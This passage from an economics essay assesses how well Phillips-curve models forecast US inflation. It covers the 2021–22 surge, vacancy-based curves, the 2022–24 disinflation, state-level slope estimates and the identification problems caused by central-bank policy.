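| Unemployment gap | Straight | 1.83 | 2.30 |
| Unemployment gap | Cubic | 1.83 | 2.51 |
| Unemployment gap | Hot/cold | 1.84 | 2.30 |
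| V/U gap | Straight | 1.67 | 2.28 |
| V/U gap | Cubic | 1.74 | 3.49 |
| V/U gap | Hot/cold | 1.67 | 2.19 |

With the longer sample, replacing unemployment with V/U reduces the typical error of the straight-line equation by 9 percent, and adding a kink does not reduce it further. V/U already contains some curvature, because it rises faster as unemployment falls. Starting the data in 1962 instead of 1985 reduces the error by at least 20 percent in every row. *Who Saw It Coming?* also found that the choice of sample mattered most.

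The cubic curve, which gave the worst result in the table, shows a danger of flexible curves. It was fitted to data from 1985–2019, and it bends the wrong way at the V/U levels of 2022, which were far outside the range in those years. At a V/U gap of 1, its slack terms subtract about 2.5 points from predicted inflation.

National data include few periods with very tight labour markets, so some of the better evidence that the Phillips curve bends comes from cities. Furlanetto and Lepetit report that in US national data back to the 1960s the curve steepens only modestly at low unemployment, but that several studies of metropolitan areas found clear steepening before the pandemic. Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti estimated that the curve across metropolitan areas was three times as steep between March 2021 and August 2022 as before COVID-19.

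Even a tripled slope would leave most of the surge unexplained. Other recent estimates from metropolitan data put the slope at about −0.3, so tripling it would give −0.9. One of the larger estimates of labour-market tightness puts unemployment 1.5 percentage points below its full-employment rate in mid-2022. With a slope of −0.9, that gap would add about 1.4 points to inflation, but total PCE inflation was 4.9 points above the Fed's target.

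### A curve derived from vacancies

That estimate of tightness comes from a theory in which the curve bends without any special assumption about wage cuts. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Beveridgean Phillips Curve*, which they revised in September 2026, start from the Beveridge curve, the relation between unemployment and vacancies. In US data for 1948–2019, a 1 percent rise in the vacancy rate went with a 1 percent fall in the unemployment rate. The product of the two rates is therefore roughly constant as long as the curve does not shift:

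u × v = A

Filling a vacancy also uses labour, about one full-time worker per vacancy according to surveys of employers. Neither the unemployed nor the recruiters produce anything for consumers, so the most productive economy has the smallest possible u + v. Since the product is fixed, the sum is smallest when u equals v. This gives the full-employment rate of unemployment:

u* = √(u × v)

In the second quarter of 2022, unemployment was about 3.6 percent and the vacancy rate about 7.2 percent, so u* was √(3.6 × 7.2), or 5.1 percent, and the unemployment gap was −1.5 points. A forecaster can calculate this gap from two published series, without smoothing a trend or inferring the natural rate from inflation. The estimate of u* can move quickly when the Beveridge curve shifts. It jumped from 4.0 to 6.7 percent in a single quarter in 2020, then fell below 4.5 percent in 2023.

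The next step links tightness to prices. In the model, buyers of labour services choose what price to offer. A low price saves money but attracts fewer jobseekers, so jobs take longer to fill. If buyers could change prices freely, they would choose prices that kept the economy at full employment. But workers resent pay that grows more slowly than normal and customers resent prices that grow faster, so buyers adjust only part of the way. The resulting Phillips curve is

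π = π* + [y / (ωδ(δ − r))] × [(η / (1 − η)) × (τ / u) − 1]

Here π* is the central bank's inflation target, which people regard as normal inflation, y is output, ω is the cost of changing prices at an unusual rate, δ is the rate at which people discount the future, and r is the real interest rate. The share η measures how strongly hiring depends on the number of jobseekers, and τ is the extra labour that recruiting requires for each unit of consumption. In a tight labour market, recruiting takes a lot of labour and few people are unemployed, so τ/u is high, the last bracket is positive, and inflation is above target. At full employment the bracket is zero and inflation is on target.

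In this model, inflation rises almost linearly with V/U, by about 3.3 percentage points when V/U rises by 1. The relationship curves only when inflation is plotted against unemployment, because v = A/u makes V/U equal to A/u², which rises steeply as unemployment falls. The middle column of the table follows from this formula, and the last column comes from Michaillat and Saez's calibrated model.

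| Unemployment (percent) | Approximate V/U | Inflation (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 11.0 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The model closely matches US inflation in 2020–24, but its explanation of that inflation is open to doubt. Michaillat and Saez based the cost of changing prices on a study of one large industrial firm and took their 43 percent annual discount rate from laboratory and field experiments. Their equation has no separate term for energy or import prices, yet they compare it with total PCE inflation, which included the jump in oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because the model fits total inflation with labour-market tightness alone, it probably overstates how much tightness contributed.

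The curve does less well in the earlier episode. Michaillat and Saez put the unemployment gap at 5.9 points in the last quarter of 2009, which implies inflation of about −0.6 percent on their calibrated curve. Actual total PCE inflation was 1.5 percent. The curve therefore wrongly predicts deflation, though not the ever-deeper deflation of the accelerationist forecasts.

### Shortages that look like a bend

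Bernanke and Blanchard added supply problems to the equation directly. In their model, V/U affects wages, and prices then respond to wages, energy and food prices, and shortages of goods. They measured shortages by the number of Google searches for "shortage".

Without a measure of supply shocks, a shift in the curve can look like a bend. Peneva and colleagues doubt that researchers have controlled for shortages well enough to tell the difference. Benigno and Eggertsson allowed for import, food and energy prices, but other disruptions, such as the semiconductor shortage, probably mattered too. Ball, Leigh and Mishra included a broader measure of supply shocks and found that adding curved terms did not improve the fit. Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier have also argued that the evidence for a strongly curved relation is fragile.

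The supply measures also have problems. Searches for "shortages" hardly varied before the pandemic, so their estimated effect comes from a single episode, and the sum of the coefficients on current and past searches is not statistically significant. Energy and used-car prices account for 95 percent of the variation in Ball, Leigh and Mishra's headline shock, so it is a poor measure of supply disruptions in general. Forecasters would also have to predict these measures before using them. Even if an equation explains 2021 inflation given the actual number of searches for shortages, forecasters in 2020 could not have used it to predict the shortages themselves.

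The distinction between a bend in the Phillips curve and a shift of it may be less sharp than the debate suggests. Furlanetto and Lepetit describe research in which each industry has a curved supply relation. When consumers moved their spending from services to goods, goods producers reached capacity and raised prices sharply, while services prices fell only a little. Average prices rose and total output fell, as after an ordinary supply shock. In such an economy the bends are real, but they depend on which industries people buy from, so no national measure of slack can capture them.

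High inflation may itself have also steepened the curve. During the surge, firms raised prices more often, and surveys and experiments show that people know more about inflation when it is high. Ball and Mazumder explained the flat curve after 2008 in a similar way. If this explanation is right, the slope depends on inflation as well as on slack, and a forecaster in early 2021, when inflation was still low, would have had no reason to use a steep curve.

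### The disinflation of 2022–2024 as a test

Total PCE inflation peaked in June 2022 and fell by about 4.5 percentage points by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose by 0.5 percentage points. Past disinflations gave little reason to expect such a small rise in unemployment. Cecchetti and colleagues examined 17 large disinflations since 1950 in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, and found none that a central bank had brought about without a recession.

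Ball, Leigh and Mishra had estimated in September 2022 how much unemployment it would take to lower inflation. The Fed was then projecting that unemployment would rise only to 4.1 percent by the end of 2024. With that path, their equation predicted inflation close to target only under the most optimistic assumptions about vacancies and expectations. If firms kept posting as many vacancies at each unemployment rate as they had during the pandemic, the equation implied a need for two years of 7.5 percent unemployment, even with expected inflation back at 2.2 percent. Employ America, a research and advocacy group that had long criticised the use of vacancies to measure slack, pointed out that because inflation in the equation depends on the *level* of V/U, unemployment would have to stay at 7.5 percent permanently unless the Beveridge curve shifted back.

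Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers forecast wages instead of an unemployment cost. Their equation was roughly

wage growth = constant + b × (labour-market tightness over the past year) + c × (average inflation over the past three years)

The equation predicted that wage growth would keep rising through 2022 even if V/U fell to 1 and CPI inflation fell to 4.5 percent by December. Employ America later showed that wage growth fell, even though V/U averaged 1.84 in the second half of the year and inflation was still about 6.5 percent in December. The equation's three-year average of inflation partly explains the error. As the high inflation of 2022 replaced the low inflation of 2019 and 2020 in that average, the equation was almost certain to predict faster wage growth. Summers separately said that lowering inflation would require five years of 5 percent unemployment, according to a June 2022 Bloomberg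 headline.

Cecchetti and colleagues combined their Phillips curves with equations for spending and the Fed's interest rate, and simulated the economy to the end of 2025. Verbrugge and Zaman (2023), in *The Hard Road to a Soft Landing*, used Ashley and Verbrugge's curve, in which inflation responds to overheating and to recessions but not to the recovery in between. They added the prices of intermediate goods to represent supply-chain pressure. The table compares these forecasts with the outcome. The end-of-2025 figures in the last row are rounded official statistics.

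| Forecast | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff, July 2022 | Up 0.8 points by end of 2024 | Total PCE down 4.9 points from June 2022 peak |
| Ball, Leigh and Mishra, high vacancies | 7.5 percent for two years | Back to target |
| Cecchetti and colleagues, data from 1962 | 5.0–5.1 percent at end of 2025 | Core PCE 2.9–3.7 percent at end of 2025 |
| Cecchetti and colleagues, data from 1985 | 4.6 percent at end of 2025 | Core PCE 1.8–2.1 percent at end of 2025 |
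| Verbrugge and Zaman, no recession | As the Fed projected: 4.1 percent at end of 2024 | Trimmed-mean PCE above 3 percent until mid-2026 |
| **Actual** | Up 0.5 points by end of 2024; about 4.5 percent at end of 2025 | Total PCE down about 4.5 points; core PCE about 3 percent at end of 2025 |

Unemployment followed nearly the path that Verbrugge and Zaman had assumed in their no-recession forecast, so comparing the forecast with actual inflation is close to a conditional test of their model. Trimmed-mean inflation fell below 3 percent in 2024, about two years sooner than the model implied. But the model had predicted the inflation surge unusually well. Its one-quarter-ahead forecasts over 2020–22 had an RMSE of 0.26 points, compared with 0.42 for Stock and Watson's UC-SV model and 0.73 for the average of the last four quarters.

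The equations of Cecchetti and colleagues show the same trade-off. Those fitted to data from 1962 did best in 2020–22 because they let high inflation persist, with half of a shock still present after a year. But the preferred version, which uses the V/U gap with a hot/cold curve, still had inflation at 3.7 percent at the end of 2025, while actual core inflation was already a little over 3 percent at the end of 2023. The equations fitted to data from 1985 had inflation falling too fast, back to 2 percent in early 2024, but predicted unemployment much more accurately. Milder monetary policy in the simulations does not explain the errors, since the simulated interest rate peaked at between 4.7 and 5.6 percent, close to the Fed's actual peak range of 5.25 to 5.5 percent.

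By the end of 2025, tariffs and other supply shocks that nobody could have included in a forecast in early 2023 had also affected prices. The cleaner comparison is therefore with 2023, when inflation fell quickly and unemployment stayed below 4 percent.

### Re-running the vacancy equation

Ball, Leigh and Mishra's forecast of high unemployment depended on assumptions about vacancies, expectations and supply shocks, so the outcome alone does not show that their equation was wrong. Employ America therefore reran the equation with the actual figures. The equation predicted annualized median CPI inflation of around 7.5 percent for the last months of 2022. The actual annualized monthly rates were 6.5 percent in October, 5.6 percent in November and 4.6 percent in December.

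A second run extended the test to July 2023. In the last five months of the test, the equation predicted inflation between 5.75 and 7 percent, but actual inflation stayed below 5 percent. The data used to fit the equation end in September 2022, and five of the six largest errors since 1985 came after that month.

The re-run also shows which parts of the equation failed. V/U was falling by 2023, but its 12-month average in July was about the same as a year earlier, so the labour market added as much to predicted inflation as before. Headline shocks had turned negative, but they barely lowered the prediction because the fitted curve for them is almost flat between −2 and 1 percent. Long-run expectations had never risen much, so they could lower the prediction by only about half a point. When Employ America replaced them with households' one-year expectations, which had fallen a lot, the predictions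 became worse, at 7 to 10 percent.

Ten months is a short test, and the equation responds slowly, so its forecasts might have become more accurate as V/U continued to fall. But the errors are more striking because rents, which reach the official index late, were holding median inflation up. Excluding rents, the median rose at an annual rate of only 1.7 percent in December 2022. Employ America concluded that the Fed should not use such models to set policy. It is safer to conclude only that this equation attributed a good deal of inflation to a tight labour market when that inflation had other causes and faded as they did.

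### Why the staff forecast came close

In July 2022 the Fed staff forecast that total PCE inflation would fall by 4.9 percentage points by the end of 2024 while unemployment rose by 0.8 points. Inflation actually fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by about 0.5. Peneva and colleagues explain that the staff attributed much of the inflation to pandemic disruptions and to food and energy prices, and assumed that trend inflation would stay near 2 percent. On those assumptions, inflation would fall as supply recovered, and slack would contribute little. Supply recovered later than the staff had expected, so they were partly lucky with the timing. But their explanation of how much unemployment would have to rise was better than the one implied by most of the repaired equations.

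The assumed position of the Beveridge curve also proved important. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued in 2022 that vacancies could fall without a large rise in unemployment because the curve would move back. Olivier Blanchard, Domash and Summers thought the curve's outward shift would last and that unemployment would have to rise above 4.9 percent. By Michaillat and Saez's formula, lowering V/U from 2 to 1 would have raised unemployment from 3.5 to 5.0 percent if the curve had stayed where it was at the 2022 peak. In fact the curve moved inwards, and unemployment was only a little above 4 percent when V/U returned to about 1.

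The fall in inflation with little rise in unemployment is thus compatible with both a steep curve, on which a small rise in unemployment lowers inflation a lot, and a flat curve that shifted up and came back down. It is clearer evidence against equations in which high inflation persists for years by itself.

### A second test in 2026

Another test has now begun. By September 2026 the Fed was raising interest rates again to bring down inflation that energy prices, tariffs and other supply shocks had helped to raise, according to Reuters' *Fed again hoping for a pain-free landing from current U.S. inflation spike* (2026). Unemployment was 4.1 percent, and officials thought the labour market was close to balance. Many of them, including the chairman, Kevin Warsh, hoped to lower inflation with little or no rise in unemployment. They reasoned that firms would raise prices less if they expected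 lower inflation. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued instead that a central bank can close the gap between demand and supply only by reducing demand, which also reduces output and employment.

Core PCE inflation has since risen, from 3.1 percent in September to 3.3 percent in October, its highest in three years (Xinhua, *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October*, 2026). Total PCE inflation was 3.8 percent, a five-month high (Marketplace, *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes*, 2026). Investors expect the Fed to raise its rate, currently in a range of 3.75 to 4.00 percent, at its meeting on 8–9 December.

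Slack cannot explain these figures if the Phillips curve is flat and inflation expectations are anchored. With unemployment at 4.1 percent, a natural rate of 4.2 percent and a slope of −0.2, such a curve predicts core inflation of 2.0 percent, so supply shocks or higher expected inflation must explain the other 1.3 points. On Michaillat and Saez's curve, total inflation of 3.8 percent would require nearly 1.6 vacancies for each unemployed worker, and the labour market would not then be balanced.

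The new episode may distinguish between two explanations that the last one could not. In 2022 the labour market was very tight, so a steep curve and fading shortages both implied that inflation could fall with little rise in unemployment. The two explanations have different implications when the labour market starts in balance. On Michaillat and Saez's curve, lowering inflation from 6.4 to 5.4 percent requires unemployment to rise only about a quarter of a point, from 3.0 percent. Lowering inflation from 2 to 1 percent requires a rise of nearly a full point, because the curve is much flatter there. If inflation now returns to 2 percent while unemployment stays near 4.1 percent, the steep part of the curve cannot be the reason, and the case for temporary shocks and anchored expectations becomes stronger. If inflation stays above 3 percent after the supply shocks end, the equations with persistent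 inflation will look better than they did in 2023.

The labour market may change too quickly to give a clear result. Unemployment was still 4.1 percent in October, according to PBS News' *U.S. continues to generate jobs, yet inflation is eroding Americans' spending power* (2026). But PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that wage growth was weak and that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. If unemployment rises while energy prices and tariffs are also changing, economists will again have to separate the effect of slack from that of supply in a single episode.

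## How can slack affect inflation and still forecast it badly?

Economists who say that slack lowers inflation are making a causal claim. They mean that if weak demand puts people out of work and nothing else changes, prices rise more slowly than they otherwise would. The claim that slack forecasts inflation is that knowing the output gap makes predictions more accurate. The poor forecasting record since 1984 counts against the forecasting claim but is much weaker evidence against the causal one, because other things do change, and the central bank changes some of them on purpose.

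### How a successful central bank hides the curve

Suppose that people always expect 2 percent inflation, and that actual inflation also depends on the unemployment gap, x, and a supply shock, z:

π = 2 + βx + z

The slope β is negative. The central bank can raise or lower demand through interest rates, so it can choose the gap. It dislikes both inflation away from 2 percent and unemployment away from the natural rate, and it tries to minimise

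(π − 2)² + λx²

where λ is the weight it puts on unemployment. Since inflation changes by β when the gap changes by one point, the sum is smallest when

β(π − 2) + λx = 0, or π − 2 = −(λ/β)x

With β negative, −λ/β is positive. In the data, inflation is therefore *higher* when unemployment is higher, although the true Phillips curve slopes downwards.

This is a simplified version of a result by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro of the Bank of England, from *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019). A fall in demand lowers both inflation and employment, so a central bank can offset both by cutting interest rates, and neither change appears in the data. A supply shock raises inflation without raising employment, so the bank has to accept some extra inflation and some extra unemployment, which do appear in the data.

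Suppose the true slope is −0.3 and λ is 0.3. Demand is weak for two years and strong for two, and supply shocks of 1.3 points alternate in sign. A passive central bank lets demand move the gap by 2 points either way. An active central bank follows the rule above, which here means setting the gap equal to inflation minus 2.

| Year | Demand | Supply shock | Gap, passive bank | Inflation, passive bank | Gap, active bank | Inflation, active bank |
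|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | +1.3 | +2 | 2.7 | +1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Weak | −1.3 | +2 | 0.1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Strong | +1.3 | −2 | 3.9 | +1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Strong | −1.3 | −2 | 1.3 | −1 | 1.0 |

With the passive bank, inflation averages 1.4 percent when the gap is +2 and 2.6 percent when it is −2, so a regression gives the true slope of −0.3. With the active bank, the regression gives a slope of +1. A bank that cared only about inflation would keep inflation at exactly 2 percent every year, and the regression would show no relation.

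Real central banks offset only part of each demand shock. If the remaining demand shocks move the gap by 2 points either way, and the bank's response to supply shocks moves it by another 1 point, the regression gives a slope of −0.04, and a researcher would conclude that the curve was almost flat.

Nicolini, Fitzgerald and Holtemeyer (2013), in *Is There a Stable Phillips Curve After All?*, use a version of the model in which this year's unemployment affects next year's inflation. A central bank that cares only about inflation again removes the correlation between unemployment and inflation, but one that also cares about employment leaves a negative correlation. They suggest that the national curve was steep in the late 1970s because the Fed put more weight on employment. The two models give correlations with different signs when the bank has both goals, but the national correlation does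 not equal the true slope in either model.

Furlanetto and Lepetit use this reasoning to defend the Phillips curve against Atkeson and Ohanian's finding. They argue that the curve describes how inflation responds to demand, so we should not expect it to forecast well when supply shocks dominate. They add that the forecasting studies did not correct the estimated slope for such biases.

The second point is little help to a forecaster. In the example with the active bank, someone who knows the true slope and sees a gap of +1 predicts inflation of 1.7 percent, but actual inflation is 3.0 percent. This forecast misses by 1.3 points, while a constant forecast of 2 percent misses by 1 point every year. The correct slope helps only if the forecaster can also predict the supply shock, or knows that a change in demand caused the gap.

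### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago warned more generally that regression coefficients partly reflect how people behaved under the policy of the time, and may change when the policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique. If a central bank lets inflation drift, people sensibly base their expectations on recent inflation, and a regression produces an accelerationist curve. If the bank keeps inflation near 2 percent for long enough, people stop doing this, and the same regression produces an anchored curve. In McLeay and Tenreyro's result, the coefficient changes even if people's behaviour doesn't, because the central bank leaves different shocks in the data.

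Long-run historical data support Lucas's argument. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found that the coefficients of wage equations shifted sharply when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down.

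But the shift can be slow. In October 1979 the Fed under Paul Volcker began a drastic campaign against inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that the campaign directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates changed substantially. One possible reason is that investors noticed the new policy sooner than the people who set wages and prices.

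A regression whose coefficients have no causal meaning can still forecast well while policy stays the same, but it becomes unreliable when policy changes or stops working. Suppose a forecaster estimates the slope of +1 from the active bank's years, and then demand collapses when interest rates are already near zero. The bank cannot offset the fall, and the gap rises to 4 points. The regression predicts inflation of 6 percent, while the true curve implies 0.8 percent.

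### Comparing states

Economists can avoid much of the problem by comparing places that share a central bank. In the mid-1980s, for example, a fall in oil prices pushed Texas into recession while unemployment kept falling in most other states. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could not offset the slump in Texas alone. If πᵢ and uᵢ are inflation and unemployment in one state, and π and u are the national averages, then

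πᵢ − π = β(uᵢ − u) + (zᵢ − z)

Subtracting the averages removes whatever is the same in every state at a given time, including Fed policy, the inflation people expect in the long run, and supply shocks that affect all states equally. In a regression, researchers do this with "time effects", a separate constant for each date.

Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) applied the method in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve: Evidence from U.S. States*. No official state price indexes existed, so they built their own, going back to 1978, from the individual prices used to calculate the CPI. They focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because a firm that charges the same price nationwide has no reason to react to unemployment in one state.

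They still had to separate local demand from local supply, so they used national swings in the industries each state specialises in. When oil prices rise, for example, Texans earn more and eat out more, but restaurants' costs need not rise more in Texas than in Illinois for any other reason. This method and a simpler one using past unemployment both gave a slope of −0.0062.

The slope looks tiny because it is the effect of one quarter's unemployment on that quarter's inflation, with expected inflation for the next quarter held fixed. Firms also consider future unemployment, and high unemployment usually lasts. Hazell and colleagues estimated that one extra point of unemployment today goes with a total of 6.16 point-quarters, counting the present quarter and discounting later ones. Rents respond about four times as strongly as other local prices, with a slope of −0.0243, and make up 42 percent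 of core CPI. The effect of one point of unemployment on annual core CPI inflation is therefore, in size,

4 × (0.58 × 0.0062 + 0.42 × 0.0243) × 6.16 ≈ 0.34 percentage points

The 4 converts quarterly inflation to an annual rate. Nakamura (2022), in *Inflation, Monetary Policy and the Phillips Curve*, simplified this to a rule of thumb that one more point of unemployment lowers inflation by a third of a point if expectations do not change. Rents account for 0.25 of the 0.34 points. Core PCE, the Fed's preferred measure, puts less than half as much weight on housing as core CPI does, so the same calculation gives only about 0.23 points.

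Other regional studies found effects of similar size. Nicolini and colleagues found that the coefficient estimated from national data went from −1.81 in 1977–84 to about zero in the 1990s, while most of their estimates from regional data stayed close to −0.3. *Is There a Stable Relationship between Unemployment and Future Inflation?* (Fitzgerald, Jones and colleagues, 2024) also found a largely stable curve in city and state data for 1977–2017.

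Subtracting what the states have in common makes these estimates credible, but it also limits what they can show about the whole country. A national boom may raise expected inflation or import prices, but a comparison of states misses these effects because they occur in every state. Hazell and colleagues also have to assume that firms selling nationwide respond to national slack as restaurants respond to local slack. Furlanetto and Lepetit cite work by Fabio Canova showing that the estimates can be biased if inflation behaves differently from state to state, or if one state's economy affects another's.

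The conversion to a national figure is uncertain too. The factor of 6.16 has a standard error of 1.80, which alone means that the effect of one point of unemployment on inflation could be between about 0.15 and 0.53 points. A forecaster who accepts the regional slope still has to forecast expected inflation and national supply shocks, because the regional method removes both.

### Did the curve flatten?

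National data suggest that the Phillips curve nearly disappeared. The table compares slopes on unemployment or the unemployment gap from earlier and later periods. Its first row comes from a 2019 study by Stock and Watson that relates the yearly change in inflation to the gap. Two of the other studies come from a review by Furlanetto and Lepetit. In one, Atsushi Inoue, Barbara Rossi and Yiru Wang used unexpected changes in monetary policy to isolate demand. In the other, Simon Smith, Allan Timmermann and Jonathan Wright compared metropolitan areas.

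| Study | Data | Earlier slope | Later slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson | National, uncorrected | −0.67 (1960–83) | −0.03 (2000–19) |
| Hazell and colleagues | States, without time effects | −0.45 (1978–90) | −0.01 (1991–2018) |
| Hazell and colleagues | States, with time effects | −0.20 (1978–90) | −0.09 (1991–2018) |
| Inoue, Rossi and Wang | National, monetary policy shocks | −0.6 (1974) | −0.25 (2007) |
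| Smith, Timmermann and Wright | Metropolitan areas | −0.29 (before 2000) | −0.25 (after 2000) |

Because the equations differ, the changes along each row are more informative than the levels. The two rows from Hazell and colleagues use the same prices and states. The slope falls by a factor of about 50 when national changes stay in the data, but only halves when time effects remove them.

Their explanation is that the earlier national curve was never as steep as it looked. Volcker's campaign against inflation raised unemployment. It also lowered long-run inflation expectations, from about 8 percent in 1981 to 4 percent in 1986, as the public came to believe in it. Core CPI inflation fell from 10 to 4 percent over the same years. A regression that does not separate the effect of unemployment from that of expectations attributes the whole fall to unemployment. The state estimates imply that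 the 5-point rise in unemployment between 1979 and 1982 lowered inflation by only about 2 points.

The state data are too imprecise to prove that the slope was stable. The estimate of the basic quarterly slope for 1978–90 is −0.0107, with a standard error of 0.0080. The true value could be zero or −0.026, which is almost as steep as the −0.0278 that Hazell and colleagues found without time effects. The estimated halving of the slope is not statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a much larger change.

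Other evidence points to more flattening. In *What's Up with the Phillips Curve?*, Del Negro, Lenza and colleagues (2020) isolated changes in demand using sudden rises in companies' borrowing costs that default risk does not explain. According to Furlanetto and Lepetit, this gave a clearly negative slope for 1974–89 and a slope close to zero for 1990–2019. But a credit squeeze may also reduce supply, which would hide some of the effect of weak demand on prices. Drago Bergholt, Furlanetto and Etienne Vaccaro-Grange separated demand from supply shocks differently and found no meaningful change in the slope between 1968–94 and 1995–2019.

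Furlanetto and Lepetit conclude that the slope roughly halved around 1990, though the estimate is very uncertain. A change of that size is plausible because firms have changed prices about 40 percent less often as inflation has fallen since the early 1980s. The change in slope is far larger in the uncorrected national data.

A study of Belgian manufacturers suggests why the slope of the Phillips curve is small. Luca Gagliardone and colleagues observed each firm's costs and prices from 1999 to 2019. Firms passed on changes in cost fairly strongly, but slack may still have little effect on prices because costs hardly changed with the output gap.

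Hall and Kudlyak (2025), in *The Active Role of the Natural Rate of Unemployment*, argue instead that the curve may be steep. Suppose that when actual unemployment rises by one point, the natural rate rises by C points. The true gap then rises by only 1 − C, and a regression that assumes a constant natural rate finds

estimated slope = (1 − C) × true slope

If C is 0.75, a true slope of −1 looks like −0.25. Because inflation stayed near 2 percent during the 2009–19 recovery, Hall and Kudlyak infer that the natural rate fell almost as far as actual unemployment. But they assume that unemployment is at its natural rate whenever inflation is at its anchor, so stable inflation can hardly count against the theory. Their version also requires a much higher natural rate in 2009 than studies of job flows found. It would change forecasting little, because the gap would be small for most of a recovery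 and the forecaster could not observe it.

### The signal and the noise

Even with the right slope and the right gap, slack explains little of inflation in an ordinary year. Take a slope of −0.3 and a gap of 1 point, which changes inflation by 0.3 points. Energy prices and other shocks move total inflation by considerably more. The UC-SV model, which ignores slack, had an RMSE for CPI inflation of about 0.7 points in 1993–2000 and 1.05 points in 2001–07, so 1 point is a reasonable figure for the noise. If the two sources of error are unrelated, a forecaster who ignores slack has an RMSE of

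√(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04

Knowing the gap and the slope exactly lowers a forecaster's RMSE by only 4 percent, to 1.00. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

| Size of gap (points) | Effect on inflation | RMSE ignoring slack | Improvement from knowing slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 4 percent |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 14 percent |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 36 percent |

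These gains are an upper limit, since nobody knows the gap exactly. If the estimate of the natural rate is typically wrong by 1 point, the error adds as much noise to the forecast as a 1-point gap adds signal, and the 4 percent gain disappears. Using a slope of −0.6 when the true slope is −0.3 also eliminates the gain. This arithmetic fits Stock and Watson's finding that Phillips curves beat their benchmark only when unemployment was more than about 1.5 points from the natural rate.

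Slack is more useful for forecasting core inflation, which is less noisy. Nicolini and colleagues report that over the 20 years to 2013, 12-month inflation ranged from −1.2 to 4.2 percent, but only from 1 to 2.9 percent when food and energy were excluded. If the noise is 0.5 points, knowing about a 1-point gap reduces the forecast's RMSE by 14 percent, compared with 4 percent when the noise is larger.

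Weak effects also take a long time to detect. With a typical gap of 1 point and noise of 1 point, a regression on n independent years gives a slope about 0.3 × √n standard errors from zero. Reaching the usual threshold of 2 standard errors takes (2/0.3)², or about 44 years. Atkeson and Ohanian's test covered 16 years, so it could easily have missed a real effect of this size, but such an effect would also have been of little use to a forecaster.

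### Do these arguments excuse the forecasts?

Policy feedback does not explain why the forecasts of deflation after 2008 failed. The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and could not cut it much further, so it did not offset the fall in demand. Unemployment stayed more than 4 points above the natural rate for two years, so the true curve should have been visible in the data. Feedback also usually makes an estimated curve too flat, while Ball and Mazumder's slope of −0.47 was too steep for the period. The argument applies better to the calm years before the crisis, when the Fed was free to respond.

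Noise doesn't explain the forecast failure either. A gap of 4.4 points should lower inflation by more than a point, which is enough to stand out from ordinary shocks, and the simulated forecast for the end of 2010 missed by 4.9 points.

Hazell and colleagues' account of the Volcker years explains the error much better. A forecaster who took the fall in expectations of the early 1980s for an effect of unemployment would expect a similar effect in 2009, when expectations hardly moved. With their estimate of 0.34 and expected core CPI inflation of 2.5 percent, the forecast for 2010 is

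2.5 − 0.34 × 4.4 ≈ 1.0 percent

Actual inflation was 0.6 percent. Hazell and colleagues conclude that there was essentially no missing disinflation. They estimate their slope from differences between states rather than by fitting national inflation, so this is a fairer test than most explanations of the episode have faced. But the result depends heavily on stable expectations. With the same slope, a simple accelerationist curve still takes inflation from 2.3 percent in 2007 to about −0.9 percent in 2010. For 2011, with an average gap of about 3.7 points, the version with anchored expectations predicts 1.2 percent, one point below actual core CPI inflation.

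In 2021 the Fed again did not offset demand, this time by choice, and it kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. Earlier feedback may have made the curve look too flat, but a steeper slope would not have made the forecasts accurate. In the first quarter of 2021 unemployment was 2.2 points above a natural rate of 4 percent, so steepening the slope from −0.2 to −0.34 lowers the forecast from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent. Even Crump and colleagues' estimate of −3.5 points for the unemployment gap in early 2022 adds only 1.2 points to the forecast at the steeper slope. Core PCE inflation peaked at 5.5 percent in the first quarter of 2022, 3.5 points above the Fed's target.

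The signal-to-noise argument explains the 2021 failure better, but it does not justify the forecasters' confidence. If shocks matter far more than slack, a forecast based on slack needs a wide range around it. The Fed staff's March 2021 forecast of core inflation missed by 2.4 points, nearly five times the 0.5 points of noise that fits the calm decades. A miss that large would have been unremarkable in 1968–84, when the UC-SV model's errors for CPI inflation were typically 2 points or more. Yet professional forecasters had seen almost no chance of core inflation above 4 percent, as Summers pointed out.

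## Should Phillips-curve forecasting be abandoned?

Among economists who want to abandon the Phillips curve, some reject the natural rate of unemployment, some would replace the whole equation, and others would only stop using slack in forecasts. This last, mildest proposal would hardly have helped in 2021. With a slope of −0.2, dropping the slack term would have raised that year's forecast of core PCE inflation from about 1.6 to 2.0 percent, but inflation was 4.6 percent. To make the case for abandonment, economists therefore need a method that would have done better, and most of the candidates also missed the surge.

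### The case against the curve

Robert Hall rejected the theory of a natural rate of unemployment in *The Long Slump* (Hall 2011), his January 2011 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Friedman had introduced the theory in his own presidential address to the association. Hall pointed out that it implied worsening deflation for as long as unemployment stayed above about 6 percent. Unemployment had been above that level for more than two years, but inflation had settled at about 1 percent, and Hall called the theory "a failure".

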